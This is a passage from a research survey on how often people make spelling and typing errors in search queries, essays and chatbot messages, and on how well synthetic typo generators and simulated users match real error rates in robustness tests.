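Despite these biases, frequencies from a log may be better than none. Kuznetsov and Urdiales tested this by training pairs of identical spelling correctors on the same text, one with noise that followed the log's frequencies and the other with uniform noise. They trained on the 94 million HubSpot queries for the search typos, and on 3,036 Project Gutenberg books for three public lists of people's misspellings. The table gives the share of typos that each model corrected.

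| Test set | Log-based noise | Uniform noise | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HubSpot search typos | 56.84% | 43.70% | 13.14 |
| Wikipedia | 65.92% | 63.58% | 2.34 |
| Aspell | 40.30% | 37.66% | 2.64 |
| Birkbeck | 33.34% | 29.27% | 4.07 |

The large gain on search typos is partly circular, because the test used the same 195,000 pairs that supplied the frequencies. The smaller gains on the public lists are better evidence that the log contains general patterns of human error. Even there, the uniform noise was a weak baseline, because it drew new letters from the upper-case and lower-case alphabets together, so about one typo in four put a random capital into the text. Part of the gain may come from avoiding those capitals.

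The model trained on the more realistic noise did slightly worse at leaving correct search queries unchanged (96.09%, compared with 96.83% for the model trained on uniform noise). The experiment measures what a corrector learns from noise, not how much noise lowers a language model's score.

Garg and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Japanese. Their corrector had an F1 score of 9.6% after training on random edits and 4.5% after training on a mix of random edits and errors from a QWERTY keyboard map. F1 combines the share of errors that the corrector fixes with the share of its changes that are right. The QWERTY map seems to have made the corrector worse because it doesn't match how many Japanese users type. Many use a "flick" keyboard on their phones, which has a different layout, and others type sounds that software converts into characters.

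A fuller version, which used maps of both keyboards, common confusions between Japanese characters and error frequencies from the search log, scored 31.7%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from more realistic noise, because the fuller version's training data also included about 3 million real pairs from the log, and the test set contained both synthetic and real errors.

### How many queries contain errors

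The most cited figure is Cucerzan and Brill's 2004 estimate that roughly 10–15% of search engine queries contain errors. They gave no data for it. In their own random sample from one day's log, annotators corrected 180 of 1,044 distinct queries, or 17%. Counting distinct queries gives little weight to very popular searches, which people may be more likely to spell correctly, so the share of all searches with an error could be lower.

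Later figures for web search are similar. Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Webis Query Spelling Corpus 2017 (Webis-QSpell-17)* contains 54,772 hand-checked web queries and lists alternative spellings for 9,171 of them (16.7%). An alternative spelling does not always mean the query was wrong, so 16.7% is closer to an upper estimate for the errors the checkers recognised. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing* (2021) quotes Microsoft as saying that about 15% of queries are misspelled.

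Error rates vary with the kind of search. Kuznetsov and Urdiales cite studies that found errors in up to 20% of rare queries and 26% of queries to academic search engines. Errors also appear in 53 of 200 ANTIQUE questions (26.5%). Zelch and colleagues found only seven errors in the 97 queries of two other retrieval benchmarks, TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020. A model's score on those benchmarks is therefore a poor measure of how well it handles misspelled searches.

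A newer collection, *QSpell 250K* (Ye, Jia and colleagues, 2025), has a much higher proportion of errors, but only because of how the researchers selected the queries. They started from five million queries in the 2023 log of a Chinese search engine. They discarded the most popular and most clicked queries, which they expected to contain few errors, and used a language model to find unusual wording among the rest. Annotators found errors in 51% of the roughly 250,000 queries that remained. This means that at least about 2.5% of the original five million queries contained errors, since nobody checked the discarded ones.

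QSpell 250K gives more detail on the kinds of error in Chinese. Annotators classified 75.8% of the errors as phonetic, such as a character that sounds like the right one, and 10.5% as visual. Missing characters made up 6.7%, extra characters 4.5% and characters in the wrong order 2.5%. A generator that makes each of the four edits about equally often would match these users' errors poorly, even if it imitated an English keyboard well.

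### From short queries to long messages

It is tempting to take the 15% figure and put an error in 15% of the messages in a chatbot test. But Cucerzan and Brill report that web queries had fewer than three words on average, and a longer text offers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that 15% of three-word queries contain an error and that each word is equally likely to be wrong. The error rate per word is then

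1 − 0.85^(1/3) = 5.3%

At that rate, 56% of 15-word messages and 93% of 50-word messages would contain at least one error. If a tester corrupts only 15% of 15-word messages, the error rate is 1.1% per word, again assuming errors are independent across words. This is about a fifth of the rate in the queries.

The error rate per word may not transfer to chat either. Queries consist largely of names and other content words, with few of the short, familiar words that fill ordinary sentences. Cucerzan and Brill also describe errors as more frequent and more severe in search queries than in word processing. Applying 5.3% to every word of a chat message could therefore overstate the number of errors, while applying 15% to whole messages could understate it. Measuring the errors people leave uncorrected in chat would require chat logs.

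Typing tests are only roughly comparable with query logs, because they measure errors per character in longer text. Desktop volunteers left 1.17% of characters wrong and phone volunteers 2.34%. If errors were independent, 5.7% and 11.2% of five-letter words would contain one. The desktop figure is close to the 5.3% from search, but this may be a coincidence, since the volunteers were copying sentences at speed and the search users were writing their own queries.

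Palin and colleagues suggest that people leave more errors on phones because fixing them takes more effort there. Autocorrection did not lower the error rate in their data. Volunteers who used only autocorrection left 2.4% of characters wrong, and those who used no typing aid left 2.3%.

### Real and synthetic typos in retrieval

The DL-Typo dataset contains 60 real misspelled queries, each with a manually corrected version. Researchers can run both versions through the same search model and measure how much the errors worsen the results, which can't be determined from error frequencies alone.

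Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, did this for several models that match queries and passages as vectors. They also tested the models on 6,980 queries from MS MARCO, a large search benchmark, with ten synthetic variants of each query. The synthetic typos came from five generators, one for each of the four random edits and one for keyboard errors.

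The table shows the relative loss, the fall in score divided by the score on clean queries. MRR (mean reciprocal rank) is the average across queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. For MS MARCO, it counts only the top ten results. nDCG@10 measures the quality of the top ten results. The search models are built on the language models BERT and CharacterBERT, the second of which processes words letter by letter.

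| Search model | Synthetic typos, MRR loss | Real typos, MRR loss | Real typos, nDCG@10 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on clean queries | 57% | 51% | 60% |
| BERT, also trained on typos | 23% | 33% | 36% |
| CharacterBERT, trained on clean queries | 50% | 55% | 58% |
| CharacterBERT, also trained on typos | 13% | 13% | 21% |

For models trained on clean queries, synthetic and real typos cause losses of about the same size. For BERT with typo training, synthetic typos seem to understate the harm, causing a loss of 23%, compared with 33% or 36% for real typos. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2024) reports a similar result for BERT trained with the same method, with losses of 22% on synthetic typos and 37% (MRR) or 40% (nDCG@10) on real ones.

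One plausible reason is that Tasawong and colleagues used the same generators to make the training typos and the synthetic test typos, so a model could learn the generators' patterns without becoming equally good at handling people's errors. CharacterBERT fits this explanation less well, because its MRR loss after typo training was 13% on both synthetic and real typos.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the typos with differences between the two query sets. On clean queries, BERT's MRR is 0.873 on DL-Typo and only 0.331 on MS MARCO, so the two tests differ in difficulty even without typos. DL-Typo also has only 60 queries, so a single query can change its average MRR by almost 0.017. A fairer test would add synthetic typos to the corrected DL-Typo queries and compare the results with those for the original misspellings, using the same relevance judgments and metric.

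These losses apply only to queries that contain a typo. If 15% of searches are misspelled and a search model loses 51% of its score on them, its average score over all searches falls by about 8%, assuming the misspelled queries would otherwise be as easy as the rest. A benchmark that puts a typo into every query would show a 51% loss.

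## What typo corpora and corrected essays show

Messages to a chatbot usually contain whole sentences, so their errors may be more like those in ordinary prose than those in search queries. Researchers collect errors in prose from websites' edit histories, spelling tests, free writing, and essays that annotators have corrected. People made most of the errors in these collections, but some collections omit the sentence around an error or how often people make it.

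### Edits that fix earlier text

GitHub, where programmers store software and its documentation, saves successive versions of each file, so it records people's errors along with the later corrections. For *GitHub Typo Corpus*, Hagiwara and Mita (2019) searched 43,462 projects and took the changes whose description contained the word "typo". This gave them 685,377 pairs of lines from before and after a change. They then used a language detector to remove program code, leaving 353,055 pairs in more than 15 languages.

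Fluent speakers labelled 200 pairs each in English, Chinese and Japanese, and about a third of the changes altered the meaning of the line rather than just fixing a typo. Hagiwara and Mita used these labels to train a classifier for each language. Each classifier uses how much more fluent the new line is according to a language model, how many characters changed relative to the length of the line, and whether only numbers changed. The English classifier found 97% of the typos in the labelled sample, and 87% of the changes it classified as typos really were typos. In the whole collection, it classified 255,056 of the 339,430 English pairs as typos.

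These are natural errors, and the corpus includes the line each one appeared in, such as "Complain if any thread trys to lock in a different order". But the writers are mostly programmers describing software, and 96% of the pairs are in English, partly because the search relied on an English word. The corpus also leaves out errors that people fixed before saving their work and errors that nobody has noticed. ERRANT, a program that sorts corrections by type, classified only 56 of the 142 English typos in the checked sample (39%) as spelling errors. The rest included errors in punctuation, capitalization, spacing and grammar.

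An edit history can't show how common errors are, because it consists of text that needed editing. *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues, 2020) compared sentences from randomly chosen websites with Wikipedia sentences that editors had changed. Annotators found errors in about 25% of the website sentences and 82% of the Wikipedia sentences.

### Wikipedia typos in new sentences

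Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, built WikiTypo, a list of typos from Wikipedia edit histories. They kept pairs of old and new words that were exactly one edit apart, had at least two characters each and contained no special characters. The list has 9,370 typos in English, 15,000 in German, 14,900 in French, 8,200 in Spanish, 4,060 in Turkish and 3,300 in Hindi.

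The one-edit rule counts a swap of two letters as two edits, so it excludes "teh" for "the". It also doesn't check that the older word was wrong, so it may count a change from "was" to "has" as a typo correction when the editor was correcting a fact.

A typo from Wikipedia also loses its context when a program puts it in another sentence. One French test sentence begins "Je veut" instead of "Je veux" ("I want"), a mistake French writers could easily make because the two forms sound the same. But a German one reads "Ich will das Album Suites & Sweets hörten", roughly "I want to heard the album". "Hörten" is a valid past-tense form that an editor presumably replaced in some other sentence, and hardly anyone would type it here. WikiTypo is therefore a source of hybrid noise, although Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues call it real-world noise.

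They used it to test nine multilingual models with 179 million to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on clean text, then compared its scores on clean and corrupted test sets. The tasks included deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (XNLI), and sorting voice assistant requests into seven intents (SNIPS).

The program replaced random words with errors from the list. Its settings allowed errors in 20% of the words, with at most four per item, but the actual rate was 9% to 15%, depending on the language and task. English XNLI items received almost four typos on average, and English SNIPS requests received 1.3. The table shows the accuracy lost on XNLI, in percentage points. Falcon and BLOOM do not support all six languages.

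| Model | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT-179M | 10.6 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| XLM-R-279M | 9.6 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| mT5-300M | 8.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| mT5-580M | 10.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| mT5-1B | 8.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| mT5-3B | 7.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
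| Falcon-7B | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 4.7 | – | – | 5.7 |
| BLOOM-7B | 7.1 | – | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | – | 5.4 |
| mT5-13B | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Every model lost the most in English, though Falcon lost just as much in German. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that this is because of the kinds of words the program changed. It corrupted 4,475 verbs in the English test, about twice as many as in the Spanish, German or French test, and it also corrupted more nouns. The number of typos doesn't explain the larger loss, since the Turkish text had slightly more of them than the English (15% of words, compared with 14%), but mBERT's loss in Turkish was less than half its loss in English. The choice of words on the list can therefore affect the measured loss.

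The largest model lost the fewest points, and the 300-million-parameter mT5 lost only slightly more. But the mT5 had fewer points to lose, because it scored only 69% on clean text in a task where guessing gives 33%. It lost 12.5% of its score above guessing, compared with 8.1% for the largest model.

On SNIPS, every model's average loss was below one percentage point. But the models made very few mistakes on clean requests, so even a small loss was a large relative increase. mBERT's error rate rose from 1.3% to 2.0% on SNIPS, an increase of more than half. On XNLI, it rose from 22.9% to 29.4%, an increase of just over a quarter.

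For a third task, finding names in text, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used keyboard noise from nlpaug because WikiTypo contains few names. The average loss they report, 2.3 to 4.3 points, covers all three tasks and so mixes Wikipedia typos with keyboard noise. BLOOM has the largest average loss mainly because it lost 8.3 points in the keyboard test. None of the nine models is a current chat assistant, so these losses are a poor guide to how typos affect the assistants people use today.

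The rate of typos in the XNLI test may also have been too high. In *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) asked language experts to judge sentences with errors from a similar Wikipedia list. The experts were told to imagine a person asking about flights in a text chat who might be careless, in a hurry or not a native speaker. For these short requests, they accepted errors in up to 5% of words in Hindi, 10% in French and Spanish, and 20% in German. For the longer XNLI items, they considered rates above 5% unrealistic, and the errors sometimes changed the correct answer.

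At the 5% setting, mBERT lost 2.4 points on XNLI and XLM-R lost 2.3, averaged over five languages other than English. The WikiTypo test put errors in about 12% of words in the same five languages, and mBERT lost 5.6 points and XLM-R 5.4. The lists and the training also differed, so the higher rate may not explain the whole gap. The experts' limits, like the ratings of MulTypo's sentences, show only what looks plausible.

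### Spelling tests and free writing

Spelling tests show what people write when they are unsure of a word. Birkbeck's *Corpora of misspellings for download* includes a file of 36,133 misspellings of 6,136 words by British and American writers. Most of the writers were schoolchildren, university students or adult literacy students, and most of the errors were handwritten.

The sources listed in *Birkbeck spelling error corpus* (Mitton, 1980) include spelling tests that 600 students took in Iowa in the 1920s, tests from New York schools in the 1930s, and tests of about 200 ten-year-olds in England and Wales in 1980. They also include dictations by adult literacy students and a short novel by a nine-year-old in Victorian England. Only one of the native-speaker sources, a list of about 380 misspellings by staff and students at Sheffield University, consists mainly of keyboard errors. That list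 is equivalent to about 1% of the Birkbeck file.

Someone writing to an assistant can avoid a word they can't spell, but a child in a spelling test has to attempt the words the examiner picks. Some tests were far beyond the writers' ability, and one misspelling of "accordingly" is the single letter "o". This may be why Kuznetsov and Urdiales's correctors did worst on the Birkbeck misspellings.

The Birkbeck file lists each misspelling of a word only once, however many people made it, and leaves out the sentences containing the errors. Without the sentence, the intended word can be unclear. For example, Birkbeck's version of the Wikipedia list gives "buring" as a misspelling of "burin", "burning", "burying" and "during".

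The passages from David Holbrook's 1964 book *English for the Rejected* show both the context and the frequency of errors, but only for about 20 children in the 1960s. Holbrook taught English at a secondary school and published his pupils' writing with the original spelling. Birkbeck's version tags the misspellings within the passages, and a separate file counts how often each one occurs.

More recent collections come from keyboards. *Correcting the Autocorrect* (Shah and de Melo, 2020) takes its error statistics from 39,171 pairs of typos and corrections from Twitter. Tweets are closer to chat than school spelling tests are, but the list has only lower-case words, without the surrounding tweets. Baba and Suzuki explain that its compilers looked for strings that were missing from the dictionary and much rarer than the correct word. It therefore contains no real-word errors.

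For Korean, Lee and Lee checked the five error types in their generator against a corpus of 729,755 errors from keyboard and voice input. The types covered 96.2% of the errors. Repeated and transposed letters, which can break up Korean syllables on the screen, made up 16.8% of the keyboard typos. This is good evidence that people make these kinds of errors. But a type such as substitution can cover almost any wrong letter, so high coverage doesn't show that the generator picks the same letters people do.

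### Essays that annotators corrected

Corrected essays can supply an error rate because they include the words people got right. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) collected token edit rates from several such corpora to set the amount of noise in their generator.

| Writers | Corpus | Token edit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Native English-speaking students | LOCNESS | 4.7% |
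| English learners at a Singapore university | NUCLE | 6.6% |
| English learners taking an exam | FCE | 11.5% |
| English learners using a writing website | W&I | 11.7% |
| Native Czech students | Natives | 5.8% |
| Participants in Czech web discussions | Natives Informal | 15.6% |
| Romani children and teenagers writing in Czech | AKCES-GEC | 20.3% |
| Czech learners | AKCES-GEC | 22.1% |
| German learners | Falko-MERLIN | 16.8% |
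| Russian learners and heritage speakers | RULEC-GEC | 6.4% |

These figures are much higher than typo rates would be, because annotators also correct grammar, punctuation and word choice, so a missing comma counts as an error just as "landlrd" does. Hagiwara and Mita report that spelling errors make up 9.4%, 9.7% and 12.6% of the errors in three corpora of learners' English. The FCE exam essays have a 9.7% share and a token edit rate of 11.5%, which puts spelling errors at about 1.1% of tokens.

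That share is not typical of all learners' writing. *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and colleagues, 2019) used ERRANT to classify the corrections in several corpora in the same way. Spelling accounted for 9.6% of the corrections in FCE but only 0.26% in NUCLE, where that is about one spelling error per 10,000 tokens. Flachs and colleagues counted 26 per 10,000 in a later set of essays from the same university, so NUCLE's low figure may reflect how researchers collected or annotated the essays more than how well the students spelled.

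Flachs and colleagues also counted errors in informal posts from the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers. The table compares the posts with essays and ordinary web pages.

| Text | All errors per 10,000 tokens | Spelling errors per 10,000 tokens | Spelling share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native students' essays (LOCNESS) | 401 | 51 | 12.7% |
| Yahoo Answers posts | 635 | 68 | 10.7% |
| Learners' exam essays (FCE) | 1,085 | 108 | 9.9% |
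| Beginners' texts (W&I) | 1,561 | 79 | 5.1% |
| Advanced learners' texts (W&I) | 504 | 16 | 3.2% |
| Web pages from .com and similar sites | 209 | 4 | 1.8% |

The Yahoo posts are probably the closest to chat messages. Spelling errors affect about 0.7% of their tokens, compared with the earlier estimate of 5.3% of words in search queries. If errors were independent, about 10% of 15-word messages would contain a spelling error at the Yahoo rate and 56% at the search rate. Kodavali and Singh's mildest test has typos in 10% of words, roughly 15 times the Yahoo rate.

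Part of the gap comes from how ERRANT defines misspellings. It detects them with a word list, so it usually puts real-word errors in another category, and it counts missing apostrophes and capitals separately. The 0.7% figure is therefore a low estimate of all the errors a user might type, but it is reasonable to compare it with the output of a generator that mostly makes non-words.

How researchers selected the texts also affects the error rates. Advanced learners in W&I made about a third as many spelling errors as native students in LOCNESS. One likely reason is that the W&I website gives automatic feedback on each draft, and Bryant and colleagues kept only the final versions. They also removed texts of fewer than 33 words, which would exclude many chat messages. LOCNESS is also an imperfect record of typing errors, because some essays contained tags for illegible words, which suggests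 that someone transcribed them from handwriting.

The highest error rate for native speakers comes from Czech web discussions, which Náplava, Straka and colleagues (2022) took from Facebook and a news site for *Czech Grammar Error Correction with a Large and Diverse Corpus*. These texts were typed and average fewer than two sentences, so they resemble chat messages more than the corpus's school essays do. But many of the corrections concern punctuation, and 27% of the punctuation errors in the discussions were missing marks at the end of a sentence, which writers probably left out on purpose. Czech users may also leave out diacritics on purpose.

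Annotators' decisions also affect what a corpus contains. Náplava and colleagues asked annotators to make incoherent text fluent as well as correct, and to remove documents that were too hard to understand, so the most garbled messages are missing. Second annotators accepted an average of 83% of the sentences a colleague had already checked, but the figure ranged from 57.5% to 98% depending on the pair. A difference of a few points between two corpora may therefore come from the annotators rather than the writers.

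### What carries over to an assistant

| Source | What it shows about someone typing to an assistant | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Typo Corpus | Which errors can remain in typed text, and in what context | How often users make errors, or what people write outside software projects |
| WikiTypo | Many one-edit errors in six languages, and how much some models lose when a program inserts them | How often users make each error, and in which sentences |
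| Birkbeck file | How people misspell words they find difficult | Most keyboard slips, the effect of autocorrection, and how common each misspelling is |
| Corrected essays | How the share of words needing correction differs between native speakers and learners | The error rate in quick messages that the writer never revises |
| Corrected web posts and discussions | How often people make spelling, punctuation and other errors in informal typed text | Whether people write to an assistant as they write to other people |

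## What chat logs show

People may write slightly less carefully to a chatbot than to one another. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares messages that users sent to human agents with messages they sent to language-model assistants. The messages to people scored 5.3% higher for correct and fluent grammar, and 14.5% higher for politeness and formality. Posts written for other people, such as those on Yahoo Answers, may therefore contain fewer errors than messages to an assistant. The grammar score does not show how many typos the messages contain, so a count would have to come from chat logs. Two public logs contain millions of messages.

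### Who wrote the messages

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to the release of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the service collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

The other log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, also contains a million conversations. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), they came from up to 210,000 IP addresses and involved 25 models. The conversations took place on a demo page for the chatbot Vicuna and on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on the answers of anonymous models. The table shows how Zhao, Ren and colleagues compare the two logs. Tokens are the pieces into which a model splits text, and are not always whole words.

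| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| User messages per conversation | 2.54 | 2.02 |
| Average length of a user message | 296 tokens | 70 tokens |
| Share of turns in English | 53% | 78% |

The errors in these logs are natural, but the users may not resemble the people who use assistants today. WildChat's users had found a free demo on a site for developers. In a sample of its English conversations, 62% of first messages asked for creative writing or similar assistance. Only 27% of its users' IP addresses are in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, but 53% of the turns are in English, so many of the English messages probably came from people writing in a second language. Chatbot Arena's visitors were often comparing models rather than trying to get something done. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes Chatbot Arena's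 interface as "gamified" and uses WildChat instead for that reason.

The logs are also old. A larger version of WildChat runs until July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in traffic late in that period, much of it not conversation, so its analysis stops before September 2024. Neither log can show whether newer apps, better autocorrection or more experience with chatbots have changed how people type.

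### Counting errors without a corrected text

Kuznetsov and Urdiales could compare HubSpot users' typos with the users' own corrections, and Hagiwara and Mita could do the same with programmers' typos on GitHub. Chat logs don't include corrected versions of the messages, so researchers usually run a spelling or grammar checker on them and count what it flags, which can differ from the actual number of errors.

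The human version of the invented landlord request reads "can u explain why my landlord wont return my deposit i definately paid it". A strict checker could flag the lower-case "can" and "i", "u", "wont", "definately" and the missing punctuation. Only "definately" is clearly a misspelling, and the others may be deliberate.

Names and technical terms cause more false alarms. In *PromptSet* (2024), a spell checker flagged almost 28,000 possible errors in prompts that programmers had written into their software. Removing capitalized words and words with underscores, which were often names or code, left 16,989. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that only 33% to 40% were real errors. If none of the discarded flags were real errors, 20% to 24% of the original flags were. The true share is probably a little higher, because the filter also discards capitalized misspellings,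 such as "Definately" at the start of a sentence. From the hand-checked sample, the researchers estimate that about one in eight of the prompts contains a typo, though programmers had more reason to reread these prompts than they would a chat message.

Programming conversations are harder to clean. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* identifies 11,429 English conversations in WildChat that contain a Python code block by searching for the tag that marks one. A program could delete these blocks before checking the spelling. But some users paste code without the tag, so the search misses it, and a spell checker would treat its variable names as misspellings.

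Chat logs also contain much text that the user did not type. Zhao, Ren and colleagues found nearly 10,000 uses of seven "jailbreaks", which are prompts meant to get a model to break its rules, and many were exact copies of text circulating online. One jailbreak appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. If its author made a typo, a checker would count that typo up to 3,903 times. Near-duplicates are common in the rest of the log too. Before training a model on WildChat's English conversations, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, removed near-duplicates, which cut the number of conversations by about a fifth, from 478,498 to 384,336.

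Long pasted documents can distort the error rate even if they appear only once. The standard deviation of message length in WildChat is 1,609 tokens, more than five times the average, so a small number of very long messages contain much of the text. A per-word error rate for the whole log would mostly reflect those messages, many of which are probably essays, articles or code that the user didn't write.

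Spell checkers miss many real-word errors. They also flag slang and names, so a message full of them can get a high error count without containing any errors. These two kinds of mistake do not necessarily cancel out.

Human annotators can separate a dropped capital from an error that changes the meaning, which a single error total can't do. For *ErAConD* (2021), a collection of corrected chatbot conversations, annotators sorted the corrections into three levels by how much the error affects a reader's understanding. The lowest level is for mechanical errors, the middle is for non-standard forms, which the researchers say are not errors in the traditional sense, and the highest is for mistakes in basic grammar, such as a plural verb with a singular subject. But the conversations predate ChatGPT, and people may write differently to current assistants.

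### Real and simulated users on the same tasks

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* reports what appears to be the only published error count for conversations from both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. It introduces RealSim, a method for checking how closely simulated users resemble real ones. The researchers combined LMSYS-Chat-1M with the non-toxic part of WildChat and discarded conversations that were not in English or had fewer than five turns. They grouped the rest by topic and hand-picked about 1,000 conversations in which the user spent at least four turns on a single task. These cover 16 domains, including nutrition, job applications, travel, cybersecurity and poetry.

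This selection avoids some of the problems with automatic counting. It has no domain for programming help, and users wrote an average of 150 words over seven messages, or about 21 per message, so it probably contains little pasted text. But it leaves out short exchanges, and about 59% of all WildChat conversations have only one turn.

The researchers then had simulators attempt the same tasks. GPT-4o-mini summarized each real user's goal in fewer than 20 words, for example "interacting with a chatbot to plan a trip to New York City". A simulated user pursued that goal in a conversation with another copy of GPT-4o-mini. Six of the seven simulators paired each of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 with either a generic persona ("a human user") or one suited to the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes.

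The seventh simulator was UserLM, which Naous and colleagues built by training a language model on the users' side of 343,951 English WildChat conversations. It writes the user's next message, instead of the assistant's reply, based on a short description of the user's goal and the conversation so far. Because it was trained on messages people typed, it does not need an instruction to make mistakes. In a test on conversations from a different collection, it predicted users' words much better than models prompted to act as users.

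The researchers used LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, to count errors in all the conversations. The next table shows the results. The fourth column is calculated by treating the error rate as a number per conversation, and the last column gives a distance explained below.

| User | Error rate | Words per conversation | Errors per 100 words (calculated) | Distance from real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
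| Real users | 9.17 | 150 | 6.1 | – |
| UserLM | 10.77 | 90 | 12.0 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 9.91 | 659 | 1.5 | 4.02 |
| GPT-5.2, task persona | 6.52 | 2,102 | 0.3 | 3.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 2.06 | 418 | 0.5 | 7.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini, task persona | 2.95 | 524 | 0.6 | 6.22 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 2.00 | 309 | 0.6 | 7.33 |
| Gemma 3, task persona | 1.98 | 412 | 0.5 | 7.33 |

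GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 made far fewer errors than people, even though their prompts mentioned typos. UserLM and GPT-5.2 with a generic persona came close to the real rate, but the paper does not state the unit of measurement, so it is unclear how close.

The unit is probably errors per conversation, because the paper groups errors with turns and words, which it gives per conversation, and compares all three as counts. If so, GPT-5.2 made about as many errors per conversation as a real user but wrote more than four times as much text, and UserLM made twice as many errors per word as real users. If the unit is instead errors per 100 words, both simulators nearly matched real users' error rate. A tester who wants to copy that rate therefore needs to recount the errors with a known unit.

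On either reading, 9.17 errors per conversation is not a typo rate. It works out to 1.3 errors per message, and a checker that flags every lower-case opening could find most of them in messages with no misspelled words. Flachs and colleagues' annotators found a similar total in Yahoo Answers posts, 6.35 errors per 100 tokens, though the similarity may be a coincidence because the counting methods differ. Only about a tenth of the Yahoo Answers errors were spelling errors, which is a good reason not to set a typo generator to six errors per 100 words.

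The results by domain also suggest that the checker flagged more than typing errors. In domains where real users had high error rates, the simulators tended to have high rates too. With a generic persona, the correlation was 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.72 for Gemma 3, while for UserLM it was only 0.58. Gemma 3 had less than a quarter of the real users' errors, so it is unlikely to have learned in which domains people type badly. A simpler explanation is that some topics involve more song titles, drug names or technical terms, which a checker flags no matter who wrote them. Message length does not explain GPT-5.2's result, because the amount it wrote in each domain was almost unrelated to the amount people wrote.

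### The same average, different users

GPT-5.2 with a generic persona had almost the same average error rate as real users (9.91 compared with 9.17), while UserLM's was further away (10.77). But the last column of the table compares whole distributions rather than averages, and by that measure UserLM is much closer to real users than GPT-5.2 is.

The column shows the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the simulated error counts would have to change to match the real distribution. For two sets with the same number of conversations, one can calculate it by sorting each set from fewest errors to most, pairing the conversations in order and averaging the differences. Suppose four real users make 0, 2, 10 and 24 errors, and a simulator makes 9 errors in each of four conversations. Both averages are 9, but the distance is (9 + 7 + 1 + 15)/4 = 8 because the simulator has no careful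 users and no very careless ones.

The distance cannot be smaller than the difference between the averages. For UserLM, that difference is 1.60 and the distance is 1.87, so its distribution has roughly the right shape but sits a little too high. For GPT-5.2 with a generic persona, the difference is only 0.74 but the distance is 4.02, so most of the mismatch must come from how its errors are spread across conversations. The published figures do not show whether they are spread too evenly or too unevenly.

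GPT-5.2's other persona, the task persona, lowered the model's average to 6.52, further from the real 9.17, but it also lowered the distance from 4.02 to 3.05. Someone who compared only the averages would therefore pick the wrong persona. With GPT-4o-mini, the distance equals the difference between the averages. This happens when the simulated conversations have no more errors than the real ones at every rank, from the most careful user to the most careless.

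In Okewunmi and colleagues' Yorùbá study, comprehension fell slowly at first and then steeply as errors accumulated. If a model's accuracy falls this way and real users' error rates vary a lot, most of the loss may come from a few very careless writers. A robustness test that gives everyone the average error rate would miss that loss.

UserLM's good result has two weaknesses. The researchers expected it to have an advantage because its training data and part of the test set both came from WildChat. They also followed advice from UserLM's creators to reject messages shorter than 3 words or longer than 25 and to prevent the model from starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here", in upper or lower case. These rules exclude some natural openings, including a lower-case "i" that a checker would probably flag.

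A test with different users was less favourable to UserLM. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing airline and retail customers with 31 simulators given the same tasks. UserLM scored 30.8 out of 100 for similarity to people's communication style. The best simulator in the paper's main results scored 60.8, and separate groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with each other. The score covers features such as politeness, wordiness and punctuation rather than typos, but it suggests that a simulator trained on the users of one chat log doesn't automatically write like users elsewhere.

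The score compares averages. For each feature, Zhou and colleagues double the smaller of the human and simulated values, divide the result by the sum of the two and multiply by 100. Applied to the RealSim error rates, this formula gives GPT-5.2 with a generic persona 96 and UserLM 92, which reverses their order under the Wasserstein distance.

### Predicting one person's message

*Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely models could match individual users' messages, instead of comparing populations. The researchers gave nine models the first message and reply from each of 2,000 English WildChat conversations and had them write the user's next message, using 46 different prompts. They compared the results with the real messages on 21 measures of style, vocabulary, grammar and meaning. Similarity was low for every model, and the wording of the prompt mattered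 more than the choice of model.

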